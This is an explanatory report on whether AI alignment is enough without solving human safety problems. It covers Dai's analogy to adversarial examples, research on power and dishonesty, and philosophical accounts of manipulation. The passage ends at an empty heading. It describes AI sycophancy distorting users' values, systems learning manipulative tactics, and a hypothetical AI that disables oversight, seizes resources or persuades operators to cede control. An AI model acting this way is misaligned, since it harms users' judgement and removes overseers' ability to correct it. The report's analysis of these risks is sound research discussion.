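# Is solving AI alignment enough for a good future, or must human safety problems be solved too?

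## What "solving alignment" means, and the argument that it is not enough

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the literature concerns machines that might work against their makers. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, used the term "human safety problems" for a different concern, the ways human judgement or values fail under unfamiliar conditions, great power or deliberate pressure. He argues that researchers must solve these problems as well as alignment. Others, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, see AI mainly as speeding up economic growth and cultural change, and reply that nobody will ever fully control how values change.

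An AI assistant can displace values that a user really holds without disobeying any instruction. For example, a person in a troubled relationship asks an assistant whether their partner is being manipulative, and the assistant confirms it without question. When the person asks what to do, the assistant ranks self-protection above talking things through. It then drafts a confrontational message at the person's request, and the person sends it unchanged. The person started out caring about open conversation with their partner. They now care about it less, have acted on that change, and may come to regret both the change and the message. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses steps like these to illustrate how an AI can displace a user's values.

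That example is hypothetical, but Claude's users do have conversations much like it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They illustrate the differences with someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead that person to falsely believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might draft a public comment for them that fails to express their position. Or it might change their values by pressing them, without their noticing, towards the view that economic needs override a forest they care about.

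By Anthropic's figures, about one conversation in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, and about one in 70 had mild potential. The researchers studied single conversations and could not follow users afterwards, so nobody knows how often users' values actually changed. They did find users who had sent AI-drafted messages and then disowned them with phrases like "it wasn't me". The users had typically asked for the verdict or script that Claude gave them.

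### What the word covers

Whether the assistant in the relationship case was aligned depends on the definition, and researchers use several. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrow and influential one in 2018, under which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later called this intent alignment, for instance on the podcast AXRP (2021). This definition concerns only the AI's motive. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what their employer wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, and still be aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

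Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described this as a split between motivation and competence. One task is to build an AI that tries to help, and the other is to make it competent enough to succeed. He liked the split because an AI that is trying to help seems much less likely to do something like cause human extinction, even if it makes mistakes.

Whether an AI counts as aligned here depends heavily on what "wants" means. Christiano conceded that the word was even harder to pin down than "trying", and said in later discussion that he meant some idealisation of a person's wants that is hard to define. In the relationship case, suppose the person wants reassurance tonight but would want an honest answer on a calmer day. The flattering assistant is then aligned only if the wish of the moment is the one that counts. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead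 of what is accurate or useful, can satisfy the first wish but not the second. Anthropic treats sycophancy as the most common mechanism behind distorted beliefs in its data, but expects that reducing it will not be enough, because users also hand over their judgement unprompted.

Definitions of alignment become more ambitious the more they idealise what people want. Under ambitious alignment, an AI reliably promotes what people would value after good reflection, not only what they ask for now. The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, once described an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Dai pointed out that this is far from Christiano's definition.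 If an operator misunderstands their own values and orders something harmful, an AI that tries to comply is aligned by Christiano's definition but misaligned by the institute's.

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction from the people responsible for it. In the narrow sense, this means things like respecting an off-switch. In his 2017 post *Corrigibility*, Christiano used the word much more broadly, for an AI that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right system, fix mistakes, stay informed, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. He also claimed that such systems tend to improve, because an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It will therefore help correct its own understanding and build successors that do the same. Christiano called this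 a broad basin of attraction, meaning that designers only need to get close to the target. But the target is whatever the overseer prefers, so if those preferences go bad, a corrigible AI will converge on the bad ones unless helping the overseer clarify them exposes the problem first.

Barnett distinguishes two reasons an AI might do what someone wants. One is trade. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could work for a wage and spend it on paperclips, and its employer would be better off too. The other is that the AI shares the person's values and wants the same outcomes for their own sake. Shared values are far harder to achieve, since small differences in values can grow very large when a powerful system optimises hard for them. Barnett thinks trade may be enough for people to do well, given contracts, law and some cultural common ground. But even if trade is enough to prevent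 a violent takeover, a hired AI has no reason of its own to care whether its customer's judgement remains sound, as an AI that shared the customer's values would.

In the 2025 essay that opens his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out what a solution would include. People must avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against their designers' and users' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. They must also gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and do so by building superintelligent agents and learning to draw out their main useful abilities safely. He leaves out what he calls complete alignment, in which AIs fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection, because he doubts that the main benefits require it.

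Carlsmith acknowledges that this is a modest target. It requires only that the benefits of superintelligence be available, so the problem could count as solved even if a totalitarian regime put superintelligence to bad use. He also doesn't count it as a loss of control if people hand power to AIs voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, though he says the result can still be bad. He says that solving the problem in this sense is very far from enough on its own. He hopes it would provide safe, superintelligent help with the decisions that come next, including hard ethical and philosophical ones.

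Whether alignment is enough depends heavily on the definition. Under ambitious alignment, a good future follows almost by definition, because an AI that reliably promotes what people would value on good reflection will bring it about if it is competent enough. But somebody has to say whose reflection counts and what makes it good, and the AI has to learn the answer from people whose judgement may already have deteriorated. Anyone who claims to have achieved ambitious alignment is therefore also claiming to have dealt with human safety problems. Under intent alignment, the question stays open. Cotra argues in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* that even perfect alignment means only that AI systems will not want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent.

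### Dai's objection to the split

Dai agreed that separating motive from competence could help break up a large problem. But he objected to treating two problems as matters of competence, namely helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Christiano had written that a broader definition of alignment would include many problems he considered much less urgent, whereas Dai considered these two crucial. Dai also expected confusion, since people could easily mistake optimism about "alignment" in the narrow sense for optimism about the broad one.

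Christiano agreed that research priorities shouldn't be settled by a definition, and that the corruption of human values by well-meaning AI was a real problem. He still wanted a separate name for it because it calls for different techniques, and he ranked it second on the basis of some estimates. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective" years (years of thought and change, which AI may compress into fewer calendar years) at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value in those worlds, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year. Other ways of influencing how society's values evolve seemed to him maybe ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the risk that a well-motivated AI would corrupt human values was comparable to the risk from a badly motivated one. He put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrived in that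 period, but was not sure how to argue for this.

None of these figures is based on data, and eight years later they are mainly useful for showing how much two careful people could disagree. They were closer on how many people should work on each problem. Dai knew of about 20 people working full time on AI motivation and nobody working on value corruption, and he suggested that even a risk ten times smaller would justify at least two people. Christiano said that a ratio of ten to one felt about right. Christiano's broader point about names also seems fair, as long as nobody treats a narrow success as the whole job.

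### Where intent alignment can fall short

An intent-aligned AI can produce a bad future by serving a user with bad aims. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. To build a dictatorship with AI, would-be dictators need a system that follows their plans, which alignment makes possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of misuse, although techniques that don't are possible in principle.

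Social structures can also cause harm that no individual wants. Even if companies and governments each have an AI that does exactly what they want, competition may still lead them all to an outcome that none of them would have chosen. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and culture.

Even without malicious users or destructive competition, intent alignment can fall short because the user's own judgement fails, as it did in the relationship case. The rest of this report is about that kind of failure. These problems can overlap. In Dai's example, Alice sees something to gain by manipulating Bob and has an AI that is aligned to her. Alice's aims are bad, but her plan works only if Bob's judgement is weak enough to exploit, and her AI's alignment will not stop her.

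### The argument in four premises

The case for treating human safety as a separate problem comes down to this:

1. Human judgement is reliable only within limits.
2. Powerful AI will push people past those limits, by accident or by design.
3. Intent alignment does not by itself prevent this.
4. The damage may not correct itself.

If all four hold, people could solve intent alignment and still end up with a future they would have rejected if they had thought carefully about it beforehand.

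Few people would deny that human judgement has limits, but they disagree about how easily people reach them. In posts from 2018, Dai compares people to machine-learning systems that meet unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This comparison gives a reason to suspect that people reach those limits quite easily.

The claim that AI will push people past these limits is a forecast. An AI might do so accidentally by giving its user more power than their moral development can keep up with, options too tempting to refuse, or, in a sincere attempt to help, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people might also deliberately use AI to undermine the user's judgement. The study of Claude conversations provides some early evidence of accidental harm, though severe cases were rare and the study did not measure lasting change.

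The claim about intent alignment is closer to a point of logic. If an AI tries to do what its user wants and those wants change, what it tries to do changes too. It can still be sincerely trying to do what the user wants even when its own earlier help caused the change. The qualifier "by itself" matters, because many people want to keep their judgement intact, and an AI that knows this has a motive to protect it. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would probably find it easy to see that it should help people understand their values and hold off on irreversible steps until they do. Dai agreed that this was easy to see but thought that actually helping was much harder. Christiano thought the problem was instead that most people do not care about preventing drift in their values. An AI that does what such people want has little reason to prevent that drift.

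It is also unclear whether people recover. Someone whose values have shifted will judge the shift by the new values, and may see nothing wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that small distortions can also compound: a person who acts on values that are not really theirs ends up in circumstances that reflect those values, and may not notice. Users' ratings of their conversations with Claude give mixed evidence. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher approval than average, so users seem to like them at the time. Approval was below average where the transcript suggested that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or against their own values, which suggests that they noticed. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave good ratings. People who press a feedback button are an unusual group, and their ratings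 are weak evidence of what happens over years.

The four premises establish a risk of unknown size. Christiano once sketched how one might argue that it is large. Human values would have to be very sensitive to their surroundings, perhaps enough that one generation of change could halve the value of the future. AI would have to speed up such change far more than it speeds up the understanding of how to prevent it, which he thought perhaps 50 per cent likely. And better understanding, available in time, would have to make a real difference. He called this kind of story "kind of conjunctive", meaning that it needs several things to be true together. That is a fair complaint, but his case for worrying about misalignment was also conjunctive, a chain of four claims, and he thought it strong enough to justify working on the problem.

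The two problems can come apart in either direction. In the table, "alignment" means intent alignment, and the examples are illustrations, not predictions.

| | Human safety solved | Human safety not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved | A user asks for a verdict on their partner. The assistant explains what it cannot know from one side of the story, and the user makes a decision that they still endorse years later. | The assistant gives the verdict and writes the message, as the user asked. The user's priorities shift, and they no longer see anything to regret. |
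| Alignment not solved | An AI disables its oversight and seizes resources. The people in charge see clearly what is happening and object, but cannot stop it. | An AI with aims of its own persuades its operators to give it control, and they come to believe that this was right. |

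## Where human judgement stops being reliable

The first premise is vague unless we specify where the limits of human judgement are. Dai uses two ideas from machine learning to address this question.

Distributional shift is a change from the conditions in which a system learned to conditions in which its learned responses may be wrong. Suppose a programmer trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photos in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. The classifier may learn to go by the ground, because that works on the training photos. It may then label a cow on a beach as a camel. The programmer would not see this problem in the test scores if the test photos had the same pattern of backgrounds.

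An adversarial example is an input that someone finds by searching for whatever makes a system respond wrongly. To fool an image classifier, an attacker starts with a photo that it labels correctly. They work out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, such as "camel", and then make all of these changes at once. A person may see no difference between the two photos, but the classifier can mislabel the second with high confidence. Random changes of the same size usually don't affect the label. So a system that fails on only a tiny share of possible inputs can still fail reliably against someone who searches for them.

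In two December 2018 posts, Dai wrote that he saw no reason to expect human values to be free of these problems. He regarded people as a kind of machine intelligence, made up partly of modules that resemble machine-learning systems and "designed" with little foresight. He thought people's values might no longer apply, or might give essentially random answers, in situations far from those in which the values developed. He expected AI to put people in such situations, whether by helping or manipulating them.

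### Occasional bugs or a small safe region

Christiano saw little disagreement that people respond to some inputs in ways they would not endorse on reflection. He asked what the analogy to security holes in machine learning added to that point. The details of the problem and the possible remedies looked to him quite different in the two cases.

Dai answered that the analogy had changed his mind. He had thought that people probably have the equivalent of software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases. He now thought that they probably "only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour around it. He concluded that AI researchers should trust people much less than they do. He complained that some safety proposals seemed to implicitly assume that the humans in them were safe.

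The two views call for different precautions. If human judgement has only occasional faults, people in unfamiliar circumstances will mostly be fine, and it makes sense to deal with faults as they turn up. If it is reliable only in a narrow range of circumstances, almost any large change could take people outside that range, even without an adversary. They may not know this has happened, because nobody can say where the range ends.

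The analogy doesn't establish the second view. Current image classifiers fail on inputs very close to the ones they trained on, as Shah pointed out, whereas human reasoning has coped with environments far from the one in which people evolved. Dai didn't measure the region where human judgement is reliable. It may well be small compared with everything physically possible, but that is probably true of any mind. His argument depends on the region being small compared with what people are likely to meet once AI is powerful, which is much harder to show.

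Another commenter asked how a value system could be wrong at all. A classifier that calls a cow a camel is wrong because the animal is a cow, but a person's values are supposed to be the standard. Dai had no formal answer, but he compared values that people learned as children about familiar situations with values that someone holds only because a cosmic ray hit their brain. The second kind seems more arbitrary, and values that result from random extrapolation seemed to him closer to it. This leaves open what makes a change in values a corruption, but it explains why he would not want an AI to treat every answer a person gives as their real values.

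The same commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai partly accepted this. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world rather than directly to the world, so if a situation is alien enough, the model breaks down and they can't evaluate it at all. The models would then have their own weaknesses. He thought many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much good an action does. A donor to such a charity can have good values but a false picture of what the gift achieves. Charities whose appeals raise the most money tend to survive, whether or not those appeals are accurate, so charities are gradually selected for their ability to persuade donors.

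### A game with creatures in it

Dai's best example of intuition failing is a future computer game whose player discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Is it acceptable for the player to shut the game down? What if they save it first, and does the answer change if they never plan to resume it? If they can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a pseudorandom seed (the starting number from which the program computes everything else), does it matter whether they ever will?

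The player's obligations are harder to judge when there are copies. May the player end this run of the game if the same creatures exist in other runs around the galaxy, some of which will continue forever? May the player delete one of two identical copies running on the same computer? Dai also asked whether the player would owe the creatures protection from suffering, or happier lives than they would "naturally" have.

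Most people have strong feelings about killing, but those feelings formed in a world where death always ended a stream of experience, took away a future and destroyed the only copy of someone, all at once. In the game these losses can happen separately, and ordinary life has never required anyone to decide which of them makes killing wrong. Leaving the game running is also risky because, as Dai noted, if shutting it down is fine, the player could be wasting resources that might create more value elsewhere.

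One commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* to irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts and perspectives. He would treat deleting the last copy of an emulated human mind as murder, because it deprives everyone else of unique knowledge and experience. This principle gives fairly clear answers about the game. The player may shut it down only after saving it, and only if there is some chance of resuming. Identical copies may be deleted if someone needs the resources.

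Dai then made up a case to challenge the principle. Two isolated computers each contain one creature, and one creature can press a button to blow up the other computer and get a small reward. It never had access to the other's knowledge, so by the principle it loses nothing and may press the button. In a second version, it can observe the other creature, which is suffering terribly with no end in sight. Then, by the principle, it should not press the button, because the sufferer is a unique source of information, and the suffering doesn't count. The commenter replied that the principle was only meant to make sense in a range of realistic cases. Dai guessed that the creature with the button should probably consider whether the creatures' future experiences would be more good than bad, but he was very unsure about all of this.

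A principle that seemed reasonable in familiar cases gave repugnant answers when the scenario changed slightly, much as the cow classifier failed on the beach. But the people discussing the game knew that their judgement was uncertain, and someone who is unsure whether to delete a copy can wait or ask for advice. The danger is greater when people feel certain about cases that are just as unfamiliar.

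### Instinct and explicit reasoning

Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed because people can notice such cases. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments. But people can also reason explicitly and have some grasp of what they know, which should help them notice when they face an adversarial example.

Dai replied that persuasive but wrong arguments are probably adversarial examples for explicit reasoning. He thought such reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But it can often be wrong in the short and medium run, and perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would eventually succeed. Shah agreed on balance, but found the case less clear than the one about intuition because reasoning has generalised so well.

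That success is most impressive in fields like bridge engineering, where people tend to find out about their mistakes. Someone who reasons badly about what they owe to simulated creatures may never find out. According to *Moral Reasoning* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in experiments who have to give reasons for a moral intuition often find nothing to say in its defence, and their thinking about hypothetical cases is highly sensitive to the order in which they meet them. Professional philosophers are prone to this too. These weaknesses can appear without anyone searching for them. Still, an order effect looks more like one of Dai's bugs than like judgement failing outside a small region.

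Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter who posts as cousin_it argued that reflection is instead the unsafe part, because it can lead almost anywhere, and that instinct holds it back. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that they should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied with the example of the computer game, arguing that gut instincts come from a very narrow set of experiences, so people can't trust them outside that range. He agreed that reflection goes wrong pretty often, and saw no remedy except to learn to do it better.

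Dai soon came to see intuition and reasoning as safety checks on each other. When they disagree, people feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and reasons towards it, or a person can be so confident in one that they override the other. Even when the warning works, someone who is confused about their values still has to act, and it isn't clear what the safe action is. Dai thought the check might often be enough against other people, with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible exceptions. He doubted that it would be enough against much stronger optimisation.

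Shah mentioned a partial parallel in machine learning. Adversarial examples that fool one neural network tend to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help. Methods that compare an image with its nearest known examples tend to be more robust. If people are similar, a second faculty protects them only to the extent that it fails on different inputs from the first.

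Another commenter overlooked how long people can take to identify the situations in which their values misfire. The commenter argued that nobody can solve the problem if people can never identify these situations, and that people who can identify them are already immune. But someone may see through a cult's doctrine only after giving it five years and their savings.

### Moral views and status

So far the argument has assumed that people want to get moral questions right. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai worried that many alignment researchers believe this of people in general, when it is true of only a few, notably moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. These few suspect that they are confused about morality and are willing to correct their beliefs by reasoning. Dai thinks Will Storr's *The Status Game* better describes most other people. In Storr's account, people display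 virtue to gain standing in their group, and they experience the group's rules as universal facts.

Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous, and another in which people were more willing to believe that God could change the laws of physics than moral facts. He also points to moral heroes whose views would disgrace them today, such as Marie Stopes, who campaigned for birth control but was an antisemite and a eugenicist. The donation figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since people can have other reasons for giving their names, such as donating a kidney to a relative. The historical cases count for more, because they show that people can be admired for their morals and still hold appalling views that their surroundings made normal.

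If Storr is even roughly right, an audience is one of the familiar conditions on which moral judgement depends. When a group begins to reward different convictions, its members may change theirs without hearing a better argument, and may feel as certain as before. Storr quotes the novelist Arthur Koestler on joining the Communist Party in 1931. Koestler felt that every question suddenly had an answer and that doubt belonged to an already remote past, so he no longer had the confusion that Dai counts on as a warning.

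One commenter objected that nearly everyone's morality works like this, including that of philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their resources), who just belong to a group that awards status differently. Dai agreed. He has described LessWrong, the forum where he has spent most of his adult life, as a place where people gain status by showing that others were not careful or sceptical enough. He also worried about what would happen to that group's habits once everybody used AI advisers to compete for moral standing.

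The same commenter had a more reassuring theory that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status competition only affects which values they pretend to have. Dai asked for evidence and received references to related ideas about signalling, but no detailed argument. Even if the theory is true, people act on the values they profess. As Dai noted, whatever concern people have for one another has not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. People could also bring their professed values to an aligned AI, for example by asking it to make them more moral when they partly want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

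In a later comment, Dai suggested that people seldom discuss any of this because admitting to holding a moral view for status lowers one's status.

### Does power corrupt?

Sudden power is one of the unfamiliar conditions that worry Dai, and psychologists have studied it directly. A meta-analysis of 132 samples links power to more unethical behaviour, and status to less. But this could be because power changes people or because people who are willing to cheat are more likely to gain power.

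Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, tried to separate these explanations in five studies with 1,366 participants. They used a questionnaire to measure dominance, a tendency to get one's way by force and assertiveness. In the first study, 204 students threw a die twice in private and reported the total, which determined how many raffle tickets they got. More dominant students tended to report higher totals (a correlation of about 0.26), so they probably cheated more.

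In their second study, which also measured power at work, they asked 179 employees to throw a virtual die five times and report the sum. A sum of 14 or more would qualify them for an extra, better-paid study. The throws always added up to 12, so anyone who claimed 14 or more was lying, and 63 people did. Those with power at work were more likely to lie. They were also more dominant, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and once the analysis included dominance, power no longer predicted lying at the usual level of significance. A survey of 664 people about breaking Covid-19 lockdown rules gave a similar result.

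Kim and Guinote suggest that the link between power and dishonesty may come from the kind of people who seek power. Their two surveys support this less firmly than it first appears. In both, controlling for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power by only about a sixth, and the effect lost statistical significance mainly because it had barely been significant before.

Kim and Guinote's two experiments with random assignment are better evidence that power itself is not to blame. In one, 141 students worked in pairs as manager and assistant of an imaginary art gallery. Managers chose the assistants' task, and their evaluations were supposed to determine the value of the assistants' vouchers. On a questionnaire, managers were slightly less inclined than assistants to excuse misconduct. In the other, 178 working adults wrote about a time when either they had power over someone or someone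 had power over them. They were then offered a small bonus for each of six puzzles they said they had solved, although three had no solution. Writing about having power made no detectable difference to cheating. Dominant people cheated a little more (a correlation of 0.18), but this too lost significance once Kim and Guinote accounted for how much people wanted to do well.

Managing a pretend gallery for an hour is a poor model of controlling an army or a superintelligent AI, and writing an essay is even less like it. Some researchers doubt that the essay effects replicate at all. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues responded with four experiments. The effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour shrank, or even reversed, when people found it hard to recall the episode they were writing about. This may explain some failed replications, but it also means the results depend heavily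 on the writing exercise.

Other attempts to show that power corrupts have had modest results. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether people with power keep important information to themselves. In one condition of the first experiment, participants with little power shared an average of 1.7 important private facts, while those with more power shared 0.8. The effect size fell from 0.24 in that experiment to 0.14 and then 0.09 in the next two. The evidence is no stronger for high socioeconomic status, which tends to go with power. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* (Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues, 2017) reports four attempts to repeat a study by Piff and colleagues that had linked high status to unethical behaviour. Only one of the four found the link.

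Feeling powerful doesn't seem to make people much less generous either. Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*. They found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour, though the effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports a positive effect for kinds of helping that bring the helper no status.

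If power makes some people better and others worse, we would expect its average effect to be about zero. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), the W. P. Carey School of Business summarises a review of more than 400 studies, in which its researcher Tyler Sabey and colleagues found that power works mainly through emotion and amplifies leaders' existing traits. Lamprinakos and colleagues found in 2024 that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it leads people to trust. In Kim and Guinote's lockdown survey, dominance predicted rule-breaking among people with authority at work but not among the rest. However, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and their other studies showed no similar pattern. If power does amplify existing traits, the proverb that power corrupts is wrong about the average person, but that is little comfort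 because dominant people are more likely to gain power.

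## Telling manipulation from persuasion, and corruption from change

The commenter who asked Dai how values could be wrong raised a real problem. People tend to approve of a change in their values once it has happened, so anyone who calls the change a corruption has to judge it by something other than the person's current values.

Dai hoped that philosophy could provide this, perhaps by showing that there is a right way to extrapolate from the less arbitrary parts of someone's values, or that some moral claims are objectively true. He also said he might be fine with manipulating someone whose values were very likely wrong, such as a person who cared only about the glory of their god, especially if that person was trying to manipulate him.

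His remark involves both manipulation and corruption, which are easy to confuse. An influence is manipulation because of how it works, whereas a change in values is corruption if the new values are worse. So a person can be manipulated into better values, or be led to worse ones by an honest argument.

Four invented cases show how hard it is to tell manipulation from persuasion, and corruption from change. A chatbot gives a smoker a sound argument for quitting, but presents it through the story of a father who died of lung cancer, and the smoker cries and quits. A student asks for the most persuasive case that the moon landings were faked, as practice for a debate, and ends up believing it. A video app gradually moves a viewer from history documentaries to clips of celebrities quarrelling, and the viewer comes to love the clips. A man who despises immigrants talks with a chatbot for several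 weeks and loses his prejudice.

### What makes an influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might instead exaggerate the benefits, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, and philosophers have tried to work out what they have in common.

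One proposal is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. A subliminal advertisement would do this if it could make people buy a drink without thinking about it. But Irving's tactics all give Tonya something to think about, so a strict version of the proposal wouldn't count any of them as manipulation. A looser version counts any influence that isn't rational, which is too broad because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date.

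The looser version would also condemn the chatbot that told the smoker about the dead father, although its argument was sound and the smoker's fear fits the danger. Some AI research comes close to this view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, gives emotional framing as an example of influence that can work through feelings instead of the merits of an argument. But a story can make people feel the merits of an argument they had understood and ignored. Philosophers could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but they would then have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is nearly the question they started with.

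Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't scrutinise an influence they don't notice. The definition also fits many worries about technology. However, it doesn't cover a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because neither the nagging nor the aim is hidden. The video app is a borderline case, because the viewer knows that it recommends videos but may not know that the recommendations are changing their taste.

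On a third account, manipulation is a kind of trickery. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant. Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy, is the classic example. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential, and promising because it explains so many standard cases, but rejects it.

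On the trickery account, the smoker's story is manipulative only if it creates more fear than the danger deserves, which is a sensible result. The student's case is less clear. The arguments about the moon landings are bad, but the student asked for a one-sided case, so the chatbot did not pass bad reasons off as good ones. Philosophers also disagree about whether the reasons must really be bad or only seem bad to the manipulator. A chatbot that gives a false argument in good faith may be manipulating the user on the first view, but is only mistaken on the second.

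A fourth account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, because nagging and emotional blackmail needn't involve any trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. The account has little bearing on the four cases, though an app that keeps sending notifications to someone who has put down their phone is close to nagging.

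Manipulation could be defined as either trickery or pressure, but then it is unclear why one word covers both. Noggle now argues that both work by causing mistakes, since a person who gives in to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks no definition will work and that influences only resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes people don't need to agree on a definition, and can instead identify what bothers them about an influence and ask whether it is a problem.

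Her advice is the most useful here. It shows, for instance, that the story of the man who lost his prejudice leaves out the most important detail, which is how the chatbot changed his mind. It persuaded him if it gave him accurate crime figures and asked him to imagine being an immigrant, but it tricked him if it pretended to be an immigrant who had lost a child, even though he ended up with the same improved values. Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. Suppose Irving manipulates Tonya into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified overall, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulating her.

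### Manipulation without a manipulator

These accounts mostly assume a manipulator with intentions. An algorithm that tests notifications and keeps the ones that increase use might arrive at tactics that people would call manipulative in a human, even though nobody planned them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined four criteria for such cases: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

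An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. If a company trains a video app to maximise viewing time, and viewers' tastes affect how long they watch, the app can earn more reward by changing their tastes. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's actions through the person's state to the reward. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a language model can learn to manipulate by imitating the manipulators in novels and on the internet.

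Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this makes no claim about the system's mind and doesn't excuse its designers. The criterion separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful recommendation that a system tries once while exploring. But it is hard to measure, because researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a system is planning. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method shows them any reasons to do, think or feel what the influencer wants. That describes the video app well, or at least the company that built it.

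Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They regard an influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, and as coercion if the person knows but doesn't assent. This scheme doesn't cover the teenager with the phone, whose nagging is neither secret nor coercive. It is also unclear how much the person must know. Someone might not know that an AI is involved, how it chooses what to do, or how its makers trained it, and even the makers don't fully understand what such systems do. Asking people whether a system has changed them isn't a simple solution either, because the question may prompt them to say yes.

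Consent helps with the harder cases. A person who asks an app to get them interested in mathematics has consented to its influence. The student also consented, but only to hearing the arguments about the moon landings, which isn't the same as agreeing to be convinced by them. If an assistant noticed the student starting to believe arguments meant only as practice, it would have good reason to mention it.

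Harm is the hardest of the four to define without taking sides. By one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how a user's preferences would have shifted if no recommender system had existed. But people change anyway, sometimes for the worse. Without the app, the viewer might have become more politically extreme or used a competitor's app. Some researchers avoid the issue by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn, because its purpose is to change what students believe.

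They conclude that without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people, and that precautions are probably warranted. Precautions don't require the criteria to add up to a definition. Removing an incentive or telling users more about how a system works can reduce unwanted influence even if philosophers never agree on what to call it. But deciding whether the viewer's new taste is a harm requires deciding whose view of it counts.

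### Two evenings

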